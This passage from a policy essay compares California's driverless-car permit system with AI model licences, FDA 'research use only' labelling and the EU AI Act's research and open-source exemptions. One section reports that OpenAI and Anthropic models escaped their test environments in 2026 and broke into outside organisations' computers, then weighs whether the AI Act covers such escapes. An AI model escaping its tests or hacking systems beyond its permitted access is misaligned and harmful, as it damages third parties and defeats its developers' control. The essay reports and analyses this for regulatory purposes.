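On 11 November 2026 the DMV used its power to impose a narrower restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV considered the cars an imminent hazard because they kept entering construction zones, even after Waymo had made changes following similar incidents in May.

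Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. In effect, the DMV has moved Waymo's freeway driving back to the first stage of the permit system. Before its cars can drive on freeways without a specialist at the wheel again, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's own dataset licence sets no such test for anyone who wants to use a model trained on its data in a vehicle.

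The episode also shows that a permit's experience requirements can fail to rule out dangerous faults. Waymo had far more experience than the rules demand, and its cars still drove into places where people were working. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company claims a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Cars with a good average record can still have a dangerous fault in one setting, which is a reason to have a regulator that can restrict their use in that setting alone.

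### Laboratory tests labelled "research use only"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the kits and chemicals that laboratories use to diagnose disease from samples such as blood. A company can sell a product still in the research phase without the FDA's usual review, but must label it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

In guidance published in November 2013, the FDA explained that it looks at all the circumstances in which a company distributes the product, not only the label, including how and to whom the company markets it. If the company's conduct shows that it intends doctors to use the product for diagnosis, the FDA treats the product as a diagnostic that has skipped review. The agency can then seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

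If a company makes a kit for finding a mutation in tumour samples, selling it to a university that studies the mutation is consistent with the label. But if the company's sales staff visit a hospital laboratory with a brochure about how many cancers the kit detects, and its engineers help the hospital prepare the kit for use on patients, the company is contradicting the label, even though the wording on the box hasn't changed.

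A 2011 draft of the guidance advised companies to stop selling to laboratories that they knew were using the products for diagnosis, but the FDA dropped that advice from the final version. A hospital can therefore still buy a research kit and quietly use it on patients, and the seller faces much less risk if it did nothing to encourage this.

AI developers use similar labels. Comma.ai's research notice for openpilot would probably do badly under a test like the FDA's, given how the company markets the software. NHTSA took much the same approach as the FDA in 2016, when it looked beyond comma.ai's statement that the driver remained responsible. Unlike a court interpreting a licence, which starts from the wording, a regulator can start from what the seller does.

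The FDA's policy also lets a company that wants hospitals to use its kit submit evidence that the kit works. Google relies on this route when the terms for its medical models refer developers to a health regulator, but most AI licences offer no similar option.

### Research and open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A company that plans to sell its model cannot use the first exemption, because research is not its only purpose, but it can use the second while it is still developing the model.

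The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A hospital that tested a triage program on arriving patients would be doing this, even if the program was not yet for sale.

Developers don't have to apply for either exemption; they decide whether their work qualifies, and a regulator may disagree later. By contrast, California has no research exemption for driverless cars on public roads, so a professor's car needs a permit just as a driverless taxi does.

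The Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The largest open-weight models are therefore likely to lose it.

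In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained which licences count as open source for this purpose. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model;
- restrictions that begin when a company has a certain number of users;
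- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Most of the tiered licences described earlier would not qualify. Mistral's Research License and the FLUX non-commercial licence fall under the first item, and Llama's threshold of 700 million users falls under the third. Kimi K3's compulsory agreement for large hosts looks like the fourth. OpenMDW and Apache 2.0 should qualify.

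The Commission is more tolerant of safety terms than the Open Source Initiative. It lets a licensor restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate, based on objective criteria and non-discriminatory. A ban on running a model in unattended vehicles might pass, whereas the Initiative would reject it. It is harder to predict whether BigScience's list of 13 forbidden uses would pass, since some items are much broader than others.

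This gives the developer of a small general-purpose model an odd incentive to allow every use, including in unattended robots, because it then avoids the documentation it would have to write if it reserved commercial use. The developer of a research-only model might claim the scientific research exemption instead, but it would have to argue that research was the model's sole purpose, which is difficult for a company that also sells commercial licences.

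### AI agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after gaining access to the internet. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

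The Commission's officials and some lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that some legal experts think it covers only models on the market, not those still being tested. A Commission official answered that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

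The lawyers have a respectable argument from the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, because it describes someone who chooses to test outside a simulation, which a company whose model escapes has not done. Article 2(8) does not expressly end the exemption when a test goes wrong.

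On the other hand, the exemption exists so that developers can experiment before their work affects the public, and that reason no longer applies once a model is inside a stranger's computer. If the exemption still applied, a company could avoid the Act by labelling a live connection a simulation. The exemption would also not apply to a model already on sale when the company tested it.

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans describe another possible argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The fault would then lie in how the company prepared the test, so the Commission might not need to show that the escape changed the model's legal status. It would still have to show that the company had a duty to assess such risks at that stage. Both companies have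 signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which may help the Commission.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. No ruling yet settles whether an escaped model still counts as research.

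California avoids this problem for cars because its rules depend on where the vehicle is. Once a driverless prototype leaves a company's private test track for a public street, its purpose doesn't matter. An equivalent rule for software agents might apply once an agent can reach a system its developer doesn't own. That rule would be easy to state, but it would cover much ordinary research, since many agents need the internet to do anything useful.

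### Permits and licences compared

The table sets California's permits beside a typical tiered AI licence.

| | Tiered AI licence | California vehicle permit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required before unsupervised use | Usually none in the published terms | A safety case, test miles, and records of crashes and failures |
| Inspection | Rare; the licensor usually has no right to see how the system runs | Regular reports; the DMV can demand data and video about an incident |
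| Penalties | Loss of the licence; a lawsuit if the owner decides to bring one | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit; impounded vehicles |
| Reach over people who never agreed | Doubtful, especially if copyright does not cover the weights | Anyone who runs an autonomous vehicle on the state's public roads |
| Cost to a small researcher | Usually free | $3,600 for two years, cover for $5 million in damages, and the work of writing a safety case |

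The two systems also apply independently. If the shuttle company built its detector from Waymo's data, it would need both a permit and Waymo's consent to operate legally on public roads. Waymo's ban also applies on a private test track, where California requires no permit.

A vehicle permit is unusually easy to enforce because police can see an empty driver's seat. The bookkeeping firm with 50 unsupervised agents needs no permit comparable to California's, and if it did, an outside observer could not see whether the firm had one.

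### The case against permits

California's rules for heavy vehicles are the clearest example of delay. Until April 2026 the state did not allow companies to test driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more on its roads. The DMV had published draft rules a year earlier. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the delay partly to opposition from organised labour, so the ban reflected a political dispute as well as doubts about safety. According to the trade site Carrier Atlas, many Californian companies tested their trucks in states such as Texas instead, so the ban moved some of the risk to other states' roads.

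Companies that already hold permits also have to wait. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). The California Public Utilities Commission, which controls whether driverless taxis may charge fares, also had to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion. It did so on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC 2026). Waymo was responsible for some of that time, since its plan was dated January. If its cars are as much safer than human drivers as it claims, such delays also lead to some injuries that the cars would have prevented.

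The expense falls most heavily on small groups. The $3,600 fee covers up to ten cars, so a company with ten pays $360 per car and a professor with one pays $3,600. The insurance and the safety case will usually cost much more than the fee. If the professor's car covers 50 miles a day, it will take 1,000 days to reach the 50,000 miles required before the professor can apply to test it without a driver. The state could reduce this burden by requiring fewer miles for a single car on a short, fixed route, as it already does for low-speed vehicles, which need only 10,000.

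Few companies get through all the stages. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received one for driverless deployment. Critics can cite these figures as proof that the process is too hard, and supporters can cite them as proof that it keeps unready cars off the road, but many of the companies that dropped out may simply have run out of money.

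A permit also applies only in the jurisdiction that issued it. When California suspended Cruise, the company said its services in Texas, Arizona and Florida would continue, although it paused them a few days later. After the order of November 2026, which covered only California, Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market. Both companies extended the restrictions beyond California voluntarily, and a less cautious company could have kept operating elsewhere.

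The gaps are wider for software. The agents that escaped in 2026 reached organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States, and Bloomberg expects the EU's investigations to increase tension with the US government, which accuses the EU of targeting American companies. A developer can also publish a model's weights in a country with no such rules, and people anywhere can download them the same day. A regulator can then act against people who run the model in its territory, if it can find them. A licence stays with the file when it is copied, unless someone removes it.
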